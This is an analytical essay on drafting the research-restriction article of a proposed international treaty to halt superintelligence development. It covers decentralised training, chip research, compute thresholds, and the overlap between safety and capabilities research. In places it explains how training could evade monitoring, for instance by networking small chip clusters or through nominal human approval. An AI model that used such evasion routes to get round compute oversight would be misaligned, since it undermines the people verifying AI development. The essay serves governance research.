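The drafters know that the wording is unfinished. In a forum discussion of the November draft, a commenter summarized the article as creating a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and then bans it, and asked for a category that could work. The commenter suggested several tests, calling them bad ideas that might prompt better ones.

One proposal was to make researchers declare a specific task, such as protein interactions or self-driving cars, and to refuse tasks as broad as predicting text. Another would make a system illegal if another researcher could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. A third would make a system illegal if testers could get it to do certain dangerous things. A developer might also have to show by experiment that the system stopped working when its specialised knowledge was removed.

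The copying test comes closest to what "general capabilities" means, but it would catch far too much. A typical network for reading medical scans works on holiday photographs after retraining, and nearly every standard method in machine learning transfers similarly. The declaration would be much easier to apply in advance, and it would keep the largest language models out because nobody could honestly describe them as having one narrow task. But it controls only what researchers build, and they could still learn something general from a narrow project. For example, a method developed for protein interactions could turn out to work for text.

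One of the draft's authors replied that the team had no good answers about the details of Article VIII, and that working on them for a couple of months was reasonably likely to be that author's next big project. The commenter also worried that a committee under pressure to allow more research could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary, a worry that better wording alone would not remove.

### The controlled and banned tiers

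Once a project counts as restricted, the CTB's Research Controls division decides whether it may continue under monitoring, as controlled research, or must stop. Neither MIRI draft gives a test for choosing between these tiers or states which one applies to restricted research that the division has not yet classified.

A university group working on more efficient training could therefore know that its project was on the list but not whether to register or abandon it. The group could ask the division, which has a duty to answer questions about the boundary, but the draft sets no deadline for a reply and no criteria for answering. Member governments would be agreeing to criminalise a category of research without having seen what it included.

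The British draft assigns its tiers in the text. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep records, developers would have to take precautions against improving the precursor skills, and nobody could pursue an activity that ministers had named an "accelerant". A MIRI-style agreement could similarly state a default and a reason for departing from it. For example, research might count as controlled unless publishing the result would let somebody train a prohibited model outside monitored facilities. That test would still require a prediction, but a researcher could at least argue about it.

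### Official lists that have named AI techniques

Governments have some experience of naming AI techniques in export law, which restricts sending technology abroad but leaves most domestic research unrestricted. In November 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a notice asking which emerging technologies it should control. The AI entry listed eleven areas, including neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), computer vision, natural language processing, planning and AI chips.

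The entry covered nearly the whole field, so any AI researcher could see at once that it applied to their work. It also appeared only in a request for comments, and the notice disclaimed any intent to extend controls to fundamental research, which export law already exempted.

The department never imposed controls as broad as the eleven areas. In January 2020 it began requiring a licence to export one kind of software to any country except Canada. The software was used to train a neural network to find objects in satellite images and other geographical data. The control applied only if the software had all four listed features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object and a step that evened out differences in scale, colour and rotation. A company could easily tell whether its product was covered, and a programmer could avoid the control by removing the graphical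 interface.

When the department moved to control general-purpose AI in January 2025, it used a threshold of 10^26 operations rather than naming a technique, and it applied the rule to the parameters of unpublished models. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule.

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Each entry names a technology and the particular points that officials control. In August 2020, while the American government was trying to force the sale of TikTok's US business, the ministries added several AI techniques to the technologies that need a licence. These included speech synthesis, voice-based interfaces, automatic marking of written work, and the personalised recommendation of content based on data analysis. The last described TikTok's technology closely enough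 that the app's owner, ByteDance, accepted that a sale might need Chinese approval.

In December 2023, the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, of which 24 were prohibitions. A revision in July 2025 dealt mainly with battery materials and metals and left the AI entries in place. Unlike Article VIII, the catalogue assigns every entry to one of two tiers, so an exporter doesn't have to wait for a committee to classify it.

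These precedents suggest that officials can write usable entries for techniques that already exist and belong to recognisable products. The Chinese entry on recommendation worked because the technology already existed and its owner was well known. The precedents are less helpful for research, because a list meant to stop progress toward ASI would have to name methods that nobody has invented yet.

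### Approved techniques only

A whitelist forbids anything not on it, so regulators don't have to name unknown methods. In the November draft, it applies to monitored training runs, which are those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer must submit all the training code and data in advance, and the CTB can approve a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run.

A whitelist would automatically restrict a completely new paradigm if somebody tried it at that scale. The earlier MIRI draft would too, but only by restricting all AI research outside machine learning. With a whitelist, developers also know beforehand that they may use any technique on the list and have to ask about any other.

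How clear a whitelist is in practice depends on how finely it divides techniques. An entry for "transformers" would admit thousands of variations, some far more efficient than others, while an entry for one exact design would force developers to seek approval for trivial changes. Article IV, which contains the whitelist, doesn't specify how detailed entries should be or set a test for admitting a technique. It is also unclear whether a new way of selecting text would count as a technique, though better data contributed more than better models to the gains Patel and Han measured.

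The whitelist also doesn't cover theoretical work or small experiments. The original transformer experiments used about 1/250 of the computation at which the whitelist begins to apply. A researcher could invent an equally important method today and test it without telling anybody, and the whitelist would apply only when they tried to scale it up.

Governments could extend the whitelist to experiments of every size, but that would effectively end research on AI methods, which consists of trying things not yet on any list. A less restrictive option would be to use the whitelist as a safe harbour, so that a project applying only approved techniques to a particular problem would be lawful, whatever its results. A hospital group could then read the list and begin work, which it cannot confidently do under the November exemption for applications. Only groups that needed a new method would have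 to apply for permission.

### Combining a named list with a general test

Another reader of the lawyer's essay doubted that any list could be complete. This reader thought the American and Chinese governments should publish a long list of forbidden activities and also forbid any new route to superintelligence that the list missed. The lawyer answered that such a ban would fail because, whatever the leaders meant, companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around the written text.

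ControlAI's draft combines the two approaches differently in its section on accelerants. A research objective counts as an accelerant only if it meets both of two conditions: achieving it would be expected to make ASI significantly more likely or more feasible, and a minister has named it in regulations. The general test limits what the minister can ban, and researchers can check the regulations to see what is banned. But the bill also keeps the broader offence of recklessness as a catch-all, with the same maximum sentence.

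The first accelerant, automated AI research and development, shows how much detail a named activity needs. The draft lists six kinds of work, from generating hypotheses to designing chips, and covers attempts to have AI systems do this work "with material autonomy". A system lacks that autonomy if a person has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each important stage. Elsewhere the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it does not repeat those words here. A laboratory might therefore try to stay within the law by having an employee approve the objectives and methods for each stage without reading them.

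The November MIRI draft could adopt the same structure with a small change. Its four entries follow the words "Restricted Research includes", so unlisted research that meets the general test could also be restricted. If "includes" became "means", researchers would need to check only the entries, and the general test would limit how broadly a regulator could interpret them. An unlisted method would then be legal until somebody amended the list. If delay posed a security risk, the draft would let the CTB's Director-General make an immediate amendment lasting thirty days.

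## Listing research that would undermine verification

Three of the four entries in the November draft (decentralised training, chip fabrication and chip design) are on the list because progress in them would make prohibited training harder to detect. Research in these areas might not make any model more capable.

Frontier training is conspicuous today because it takes thousands of specialised chips, packed into a few buildings, that are connected by very fast links and use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The fast links also help inspectors inside a building, because training with current methods needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished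 model does. An operator with slow links could run a chatbot but would struggle to train a new one.

### Decentralised training

In a conventional training run, chips work on separate batches of data and share the resulting adjustments to the model before the next step. They do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

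Low-communication methods reduce the data sent between sites. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then the sites combine their changes into one shared version and repeat the process from that version. Other techniques make each exchange smaller by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to fewer digits.

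The copies of the model diverge while the sites train them separately, so the combined model learns less from the same computation. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single data centre.

Developers have nevertheless trained fairly large models over the internet:

| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Participants |
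|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (late 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 on average, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 in all |

The FLOP figures for the two 2026 runs come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). By the same rule, Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained in 2025, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over links of one gigabit per second.

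The communication now takes much less time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, which they had compressed more than 146-fold. INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, needed over eight minutes per exchange. Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%, but it dates from 2023.

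Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier runs. It found that internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs 5-fold, but thought internet runs were unlikely to catch up this decade. For an agreement like MIRI's, the training cap of 10^24 FLOP is a more relevant comparison than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used almost half that much computation, and every run in the table exceeded the 10^22 threshold for monitoring.

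The draft's chip rules alone would have covered the training of Covenant-72B. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which together are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so the draft would have required every participant to keep its chips in a monitored facility.

Pluralis-8B is a harder case because most of its participants used consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster and produced a model nearly as good as one trained centrally. The paper's throughput figures imply that the whole pool was equivalent to only about 40 H100s. The draft would still have prohibited the run, because it bars owners from networking small clusters to get round the 16-chip limit, but inspectors would have had no large building to find. The research entry is meant to stop such methods from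 improving.

It may be too late to restrict research on training over the internet. Epoch AI thinks existing techniques, used together, could probably support such training at frontier scale, although developers have not yet tried many of them at scale or in combination. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) is more cautious. Its experiments on different types of graphics cards in separate locations stopped at 1 billion parameters, and it expects models of around 70 billion or more to need new strategies. If Epoch AI is right, the main obstacle is now gathering enough chips, and a research ban would do much less than tracking chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) similarly argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce how many they need.

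Volunteers might together supply a lot of computing power. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, would have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twenty times the cap. Kryś and colleagues warn against using that figure as a direct estimate for AI training, which is a very different kind of work. People would presumably also be less willing to volunteer their computers for AI training that was a serious crime than for medical research.

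### What a ban on decentralised training would cost

Large companies also want to train across several sites, because the most demanding runs need more power than one place can easily supply. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google have already trained models across multiple data centres. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes work by Google, Cisco and Marvell on networks that join clusters in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run split among a dozen sites, although developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

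Reliability is another motive. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team simulated 2.4 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. A conventional system that could shrink to work around failed chips spent 40% of its time on useful work. Splitting the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for one another raised this to 86%.

The agreement would remove most of these benefits even without a ban on the research. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s could complete the largest lawful training run in about 12 days, so nobody would need a dozen power stations or millions of chips to train one model. Banning this research would therefore sacrifice much less under a training cap than it would today.

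Two benefits would remain. Owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, could contribute to a model without handing the data to anyone else or sending it abroad. People without a data centre could also train their own models. Wiggers (2026) points out in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that the cost and energy use of training put advanced models out of reach for many academics and smaller laboratories. Under the agreement they could rent chips in a monitored facility, but they would depend on its owner and need the inspectors' approval.

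Some losses to small institutions would come from the cap on training compute rather than the research list. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces an open academic project for which a foundation donated computing time. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. This training would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the cap would prohibit regardless of how the researchers connected their chips.

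The November wording covers only methods that would help someone escape monitoring or the training thresholds, so it seems to leave a company free to link its own declared data centres. But the same method can serve both purposes. INTELLECT-1's developers used DiLoCo to train over the internet, and the Google team built on it to keep a large cluster running through hardware failures.

A regulator could instead classify research on training across declared sites as controlled and ban work aimed at home connections or consumer hardware. Published results from the controlled research would still help anyone who wanted to adapt them, so publication would need limits too.

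Barnett suggests responses that restrict hardware instead of research. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would limit the size of the model each could hold, or lower the limit on their computing power. A memory cap would do less against systems such as Agora, which divides one model among many participants. Barnett also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, which would mean monitoring the communications of many people with no connection to AI.

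### Why the limit is 16 chips

The case for listing decentralised training is closely tied to the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues assume that a cluster uses eight-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's usual speed, and runs at half its theoretical maximum speed. These cancel out, so 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24.

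Somebody could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily on undeclared chips, but crossing the upper one would be slow and impractical. The drafters also chose 16 to spare hobbyists and because smaller clusters are much harder to find. They still expect this limit to be difficult to enforce and say it may have to fall to 8.

The two-year figure holds only if each cluster works alone. Ten clusters cooperating without any loss of efficiency would need about ten weeks, so the drafters see decentralised training as a threat to the limit.

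Faster chips would instead change how many chips it takes to reach the limit and what they cost. A cluster at the limit would still take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, because the limit counts H100-equivalents. Seven B200s already reach the limit, and if progress continued for long enough, an ordinary gaming computer might too. The rule would then apply to the hobbyists whom the drafters meant to leave alone.

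For a similar reason, *Article VIII* in the earlier MIRI draft lists training methods optimised for "widely available or consumer hardware". That could cover a programmer's discovery of a better way to adapt a small model on a laptop. The November draft drops the phrase, but its notes mention research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently as a possible later addition. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The argument for listing this research is that governments might then not have to decide whether to monitor those computers. The drawback is that software for people with cheap computers would become suspect because it needs little computing power.

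### Chip design and fabrication

Scher and colleagues want to restrict chip design because more efficient chips make a data centre easier to conceal. They write that AI chips become substantially more efficient every year but do not give a rate. NVIDIA's own ratings give a rough estimate. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on up to 700 watts, and the B200, announced two years later, about 2,250 trillion on up to 1,000 watts. The B200 therefore performs 1.6 times as many operations per watt, a gain of about 26% a year.

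One pair of chips doesn't establish a trend, so the table below also shows faster rates. The power column covers the chips, but not the cooling, in a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that is about the smallest cluster intelligence services could probably find. The last column applies the same rates to the $500,000 price of 16 H100s, although price and efficiency may not improve together.

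| Improvement per year | Gain over five years | Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Price of 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 MW | $500,000 |
| 26% | 3.2 times | 2.2 MW | $157,000 |
| 40% | 5.4 times | 1.3 MW | $93,000 |
| 60% | 10.5 times | 0.7 MW | $48,000 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cluster's electricity demand would fall from that of about 5,600 households to that of fewer than 1,800, using Kryś and colleagues' conversion. Investigators relying on electricity records would find the cluster much harder to spot.

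However, a better design affects only future chips. Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. If that worked, they would know where the efficient chips were and wouldn't need to search for them by their power use. The chips missing from the records would mostly be older ones, which new designs would not make more efficient. A ban on design research would therefore help mainly if production tracking failed.

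Tracking AI chips is likely to work because a few companies dominate their production. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips probably come from two or three of TSMC's plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

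The case for listing fabrication research is stronger because it could end this concentration. If somebody discovered how to make good AI chips without enormous factories, inspectors could no longer monitor production by watching a handful of sites. Barnett calls this possibility speculative and unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. But the agreement might also last for decades, so such a process could mature while it is in force.

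The draft's entry goes much further than this danger requires. It covers any advance in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components", including one that only TSMC could use in a factory where inspectors are already present. The burden would also fall more heavily on China, which has begun to build its own supply chain for AI chips. A freeze on fabrication research would tend to preserve its dependence on foreign suppliers. Under the draft, China could buy finished chips fairly freely, but it would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, including the United States, to buy the machines to make them.

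### Narrower rules for chips

A training cap would end the power problems of giant training runs, but better chips would still be useful because the agreement lets people go on using existing models, possibly for decades. If chip efficiency stopped improving, a service that drew 7 MW at the start would still draw 7 MW five years later, whereas with better chips it might draw 2.2 MW. Users and anyone else on the same electricity grid would pay for the difference.

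Listing this research would also affect fields outside AI. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring production would have little effect on other industries because inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a phone chip. Research is harder to separate. Some of the same manufacturing processes make both AI and phone chips, so a discovery that lowered a phone's power use could also improve AI chips. Scientists who simulate proteins or the climate use much of the same hardware as AI developers and would have to manage with the current generation.

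One alternative is to list only designs above a performance threshold. A threshold set at the speed of an H100 would leave phone chips and most other processors unrestricted, and a designer could calculate in advance whether a project would cross it. But it would also permit a chip as fast as an H100 that used a tenth of the power, which would lower electricity bills but make investigators' work harder. Adding a limit on performance per watt would close that gap, but it would again block most of the energy savings.

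A threshold for single chips is also a poor guide to what many slower chips could do together. Kryś and colleagues suggest basing export controls more on memory speed and on the equipment that connects chips within a server. A research list could similarly restrict research on designs with very fast connections between chips, which matter more for large-scale training than for phones. But running large models also requires several connected chips, so the restriction would slow improvements in permitted services too.

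The other alternative is to leave chip design unrestricted and rely on tracking production. The Executive Council could still limit how many AI chips factories make each year. The draft already gives it this power so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. The limit would have to be set in H100-equivalents instead of chips, because better designs would otherwise allow more computing power under the same limit. Fabrication research would stay on the list only where it might let somebody make AI chips outside the monitored factories.

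This seems the better arrangement as long as production remains concentrated. It keeps most of the benefits of chip research, and inspectors would have to watch only a few factories instead of every engineer who works on processors. It would be a poor choice if a large producer stayed outside the agreement or refused inspection. The draft would halt AI chip production at any member's factory that inspectors could not track. Members would respond to an outsider first with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its ASI development by other means. A freeze on published chip research might also slow the outsider a little, but it would slow everyone else too.

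## Sorting borderline projects

A reviewer applying the November draft would find chip projects fairly easy to place, because the draft lists nearly all research on better AI chips. Training methods are harder. The draft has no procedure for reviewers, but its wording implies five questions:

1. Does the project improve methods for training general-purpose AI systems? A related definition in Article II covers network designs, training algorithms, and the selection and generation of data. It leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.
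2. Would the improvement "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence?
3. Would it "dramatically" reduce the computational resources required?
4. Would it help somebody develop ASI outside monitored facilities or evade the training thresholds?
5. Does it concern one application, such as drug discovery, without advancing general cognitive capabilities?

A general training method qualifies for restriction if it produces a significant capability gain or a dramatic saving. It also qualifies if it weakens monitoring, whatever its effect on capability.

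### Nine known projects

The table applies these questions to nine projects. The draft has no test for separating its two tiers, so restricted work counts here as controlled unless publishing it would let someone outside monitored facilities match a model that the training cap prohibits.

| Project | Reported result | Likely class | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | Beat the best English–German translation scores by over 2 points | Unrestricted as a proposal, banned as a result | "general-purpose" |
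| Training from human feedback (OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022) | People preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion | Controlled | "significantly" |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025) | Score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% | Banned | "capabilities" |
| Faster attention (FlashAttention, 2022) | Training 15% faster for one model, 3 times as fast for another | Controlled | "computational resources" |
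| Eight-bit arithmetic (DeepSeek-V3, 2024) | Training error within 0.25% of the 16-bit result | Controlled | "dramatically" |
| Synthetic training data (Microsoft's phi-1, 2023) | 50.6% on a programming test after four days' training on eight chips | Controlled | "methods for training" |
| Sparse autoencoders (Anthropic, 2024) | Millions of recognisable features inside Claude 3 Sonnet | Unrestricted | "materially advance" |
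| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind, 2021) | Typical error in protein structures under 1 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method | Unrestricted | "specific applications" |
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Solved three of six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad | Controlled | "general cognitive capabilities" |

In 2017 the transformer would have looked like an application project. Its inventors wanted better machine translation, and a reviewer who saw only a proposal would probably have exempted it. The finished paper was more concerning because the team had also tried the design on grammatical analysis and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability 7.2-fold. That saving would let 16 H100s match a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over three months instead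 of two years, which would justify a ban. But no reviewer could have calculated the saving from the translation scores, since much of the advantage appeared only in larger models.

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. For the largest version of InstructGPT, this took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. People clearly liked the results, but a reviewer would have to decide whether a more helpful model is a significantly more capable one. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) cites an experiment in which a model trained this way beat its original version on almost all evaluations. That result is enough to put the method on the list, but probably not enough to ban it.

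DeepSeek's reasoning method belongs in the banned class. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever it did in the successful ones. The trained model solves most of the problems at the first attempt, and publishing the method would let people improve powerful models they have already downloaded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that such training changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, without adding new ones. A developer could therefore argue that the method doesn't increase "capabilities", but a reviewer concerned with danger should judge what a model does in normal use.

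Whether FlashAttention saves "computational resources" depends on how they are measured. In a transformer, attention compares each word of a text with the others, and ordinary software writes the large table of results to a chip's slower memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory and gets the same answer. It performs slightly more arithmetic, so it saves no FLOP, but it runs faster and can save two thirds of the chip-hours. Chip-hours make more sense as the measure for the 16-chip limit, which works by making large training runs slow.

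Eight-bit arithmetic raises a similar problem. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't use the extra speed to fit a bigger run under the cap. But the run still finishes sooner. The two-year figure for 16 H100s already assumes eight-bit training, and on chips with fast four-bit arithmetic, a reliable four-bit method could cut it to about one year. A twofold saving equals about eight months of progress at the historical rate, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether that is dramatic.

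Microsoft trained phi-1 partly on programming textbooks and exercises that an OpenAI model had written. The training took less than 10^21 FLOP, so the draft would not have required anyone to report it. The definition in Article II counts "data generation" as a method for creating frontier models, but Article VIII refers to "methods for training", so a developer could argue that writing textbooks is not training. More specific rules could avoid this argument. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it covers.

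A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to one subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The technique does not change the model's parameters, so a reviewer could restrict it only by arguing that a better understanding of models materially advances work toward ASI. That understanding might do so if engineers used the features to design better training, but this would require a separate project, which a reviewer could restrict instead.

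Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaProof are each very good at one thing. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence and can't do much else. AlphaProof combines a language model with reinforcement learning to write proofs that a computer can check. Mathematics is a narrow subject, but DeepSeek also used learning from checkable answers to train its reasoning model, so the reviewer should let people use AlphaProof to prove theorems while monitoring research on how to train such systems.

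### Predicting what a result will lead to

Four of the nine decisions, including those on the transformer and human feedback, depend on the size of the gain or saving, which a reviewer could not know from a proposal. Scher calls predicting the downstream effects of research "inherently difficult".

Besides the difficulty of measuring a result at small scale, reviewers would struggle to predict how it will be combined with other work. A result often becomes important only then. FlashAttention, for example, sped up attention and made it cheaper to train models on long texts, and reasoning models need to produce very long texts. A reviewer in 2022 could have measured FlashAttention's speed exactly without foreseeing that use.

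Scher proposes reviewing controlled projects before they begin and again before their results are published. The early review can stop a project before anyone learns a dangerous method, but the reviewer knows only the topic and the plan. By the later review, the researchers have measured the gain and may have tried the method on several tasks. A regulator could therefore ask broad questions about the topic at the start and apply the terms "significantly" and "dramatically" only to finished results. The transformer would probably have passed the early review and failed the later one, but by then its eight inventors and some of their colleagues would have known how it worked.

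### The case for and against exempting safety research

Article VIII exempts applications but not safety research. A separate provision allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but it applies to permission for training runs, not to research into methods. The omission is serious because the halt is meant to allow time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a record of success in alignment research over several years. A list that stopped this research would prolong the halt.

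The argument against a general exemption is that alignment work often makes models more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives the example of training models to satisfy users' preferences, which tends to make the models more intelligent because users prefer smarter ones.

Training on human feedback is the clearest borderline case. Researchers describe it as an alignment technique, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it is also commercially valuable, because it trains models to be helpful and to avoid insulting people. Companies would therefore want it even if they were not worried about catastrophe.

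Some researchers acknowledge the problem in their own papers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a study of learning from human feedback, accepts in its risk assessment that better models of human preferences might bring further capability gains and hasten the danger. Its experiments used only small simulated control tasks. *SuperHF* (2023) describes a simpler alternative to the usual method and raises the concern that easier training could make chatbots more usable and attract more investment. A reviewer applying the November wording would have no reason to consider effects that work through investment. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) similarly acknowledges that advances in alignment could make more capable models easier to develop.

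Other safety work has little effect on capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a system recognises inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this, but researchers have also improved detection without substantially improving accuracy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than a general increase in capability would be expected to.

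Defenders of safety research also argue that its side effects on capabilities are small enough to accept. If ten people work on capabilities for every equally skilled person who works on safety, moving all the safety researchers to capabilities would speed up progress by about 10% and end safety work. The side effects of safety research must speed up progress by less than that. This argument is good today but would be weaker during a halt. If Scher is right that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its present level, an exempt safety field that stayed the same size would have at least as many people as the remaining frontier research. Its side effects could then become a major source of capabilities progress.

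### Separating the two by motive or content

One way to separate safety research from capabilities research is by the researcher's aim. People usually state their aims openly, and they can judge their own motives more easily than the distant effects of a paper. But many people study the inner workings of neural networks out of curiosity. A company might also train a frontier model sincerely intending to study its safety, and the model would be just as capable.

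Motives are also easy to misrepresent. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. It describes some of this work as "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper. Researchers already have reason to use the safety label when they apply for grants, and many more would use it if it also protected them from prison.

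A reviewer could instead judge a project by its content. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* includes research on whether a system could cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations, and on giving systems objectives that don't reward deception. Work that increases AI's general competence qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. That exception is reasonable for a nonprofit choosing what to support, but in a criminal law it would require reviewers to judge motive again, because a frontier laboratory could write such a plan.

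*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a more practical distinction. Mainstream researchers try to improve a system's average performance and show what it can do, while alignment researchers need to limit the worst outcomes and show what nobody can make it do. A reviewer could apply this distinction by asking what would count as success for a proposed project. A project that aims to raise an average score would need scrutiny even if a safety team proposed it, while one that looks for rare failures would usually be acceptable. The distinction is imperfect because companies also want to remove rare failures that make a product hard to sell, such as an agent deleting a customer's files once in a thousand tasks.

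Testing for dangerous abilities is harder to classify. Evaluators need to find out the most a model can do, so they look for ways to bring out abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes more reliable methods for this among its research priorities. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), cautions that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Under the November wording, the entry on training methods would not cover an evaluator who found a powerful new prompt but could cover one who got the same result by retraining the model. A rule based on the result would treat them alike, for instance by allowing both projects but reviewing the methods before publication.

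### Measuring the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose sorting borderline projects by experiment. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety goal and how much it changes general abilities, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A method is clearly beneficial if it improves safety and leaves general ability roughly unchanged. If it improves both, the effect is mixed, because greater ability can make a system either safer or more dangerous.

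Their paper also provides a form for researchers to complete, which *The Expertise Problem* and *SuperHF* both used. Its questions cover whether the work advances tasks that people normally regard as capabilities research, whether it helps with reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether safety improves only as a result of other improvements. These questions are more detailed than anything in Article VIII, but researchers assess their own work, so a regulator would have to check their answers.

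Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, measured how closely results on safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers report progress, track general capabilities. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

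| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
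| Refusal to echo a user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A developer could improve its score on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

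They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to the results. People defend research on robustness, for example, by arguing that withstanding an attack is different from being clever. That argument held for the prompts written to defeat safeguards, but an older test made of deliberately misleading questions had a correlation of 81.5%. Two measures of the same property could also give different results. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One standard measure of calibration had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy and another had 95.5%, because the second also rewards correct answers.

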